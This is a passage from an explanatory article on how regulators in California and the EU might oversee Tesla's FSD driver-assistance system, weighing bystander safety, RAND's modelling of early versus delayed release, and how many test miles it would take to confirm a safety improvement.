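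California's new rules give the public's representatives some of this control. Police can send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and local officials can declare an emergency zone that the company's cars must leave within two minutes. In the EU, national officials vote on behalf of their citizens, but ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that they vote behind closed doors and that outside groups have no formal way to ask questions or comment. The decision also affects companies other than Tesla, because the European Commission must propose changes to the general rules on driver assistance if the exemption passes.

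A regulator could also require that testing leave bystanders no worse off than ordinary traffic does. It would need separate figures for bystanders, because a system that prevented many collisions between cars but hit slightly more cyclists would still lower the total number of collisions. Tesla's definition of a collision can exclude a crash that hits a pedestrian, so its published rates can't show whether FSD meets this condition.

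### The cost of waiting

Bystanders also die while a safer product waits for approval. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report on fully automated cars, compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modelled road deaths under hundreds of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Releasing them early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, in many cases more than half a million. The early cars prevented some deaths in each year that the stricter policies would have kept them off the road.

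The result depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers when they are released. Kalra and Paddock had shown a year earlier how hard it is to establish this by test driving, so a regulator may not know whether a new car is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous. The model also concerned cars that drive themselves, whereas the safety of a supervised beta depends on its customers' attention. Early release also saves different people from those it kills, which matters if those killed never agreed to take part.

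Tesla's own figures give a rough idea of how many collisions delaying FSD might add in Europe. Its European owners had about 223 major collisions a month while driving manually in 2025. After adjusting for road type, the rate for American customers with FSD was 14% lower. If FSD caused that difference and every European owner used it for every mile, each month of delay would mean about 31 extra major collisions. If the difference arose because owners switch FSD off when driving gets difficult, delay would not add any collisions.

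Waiting for the Dutch results would help distinguish between these possibilities only if the effect were large. If the system halved the rate of major collisions, the improvement would probably be detectable within 100 million miles, which the Dutch cars could cover in a year or two. Confirming a 14% improvement would take more than a billion miles, or over a decade of driving by those cars alone.
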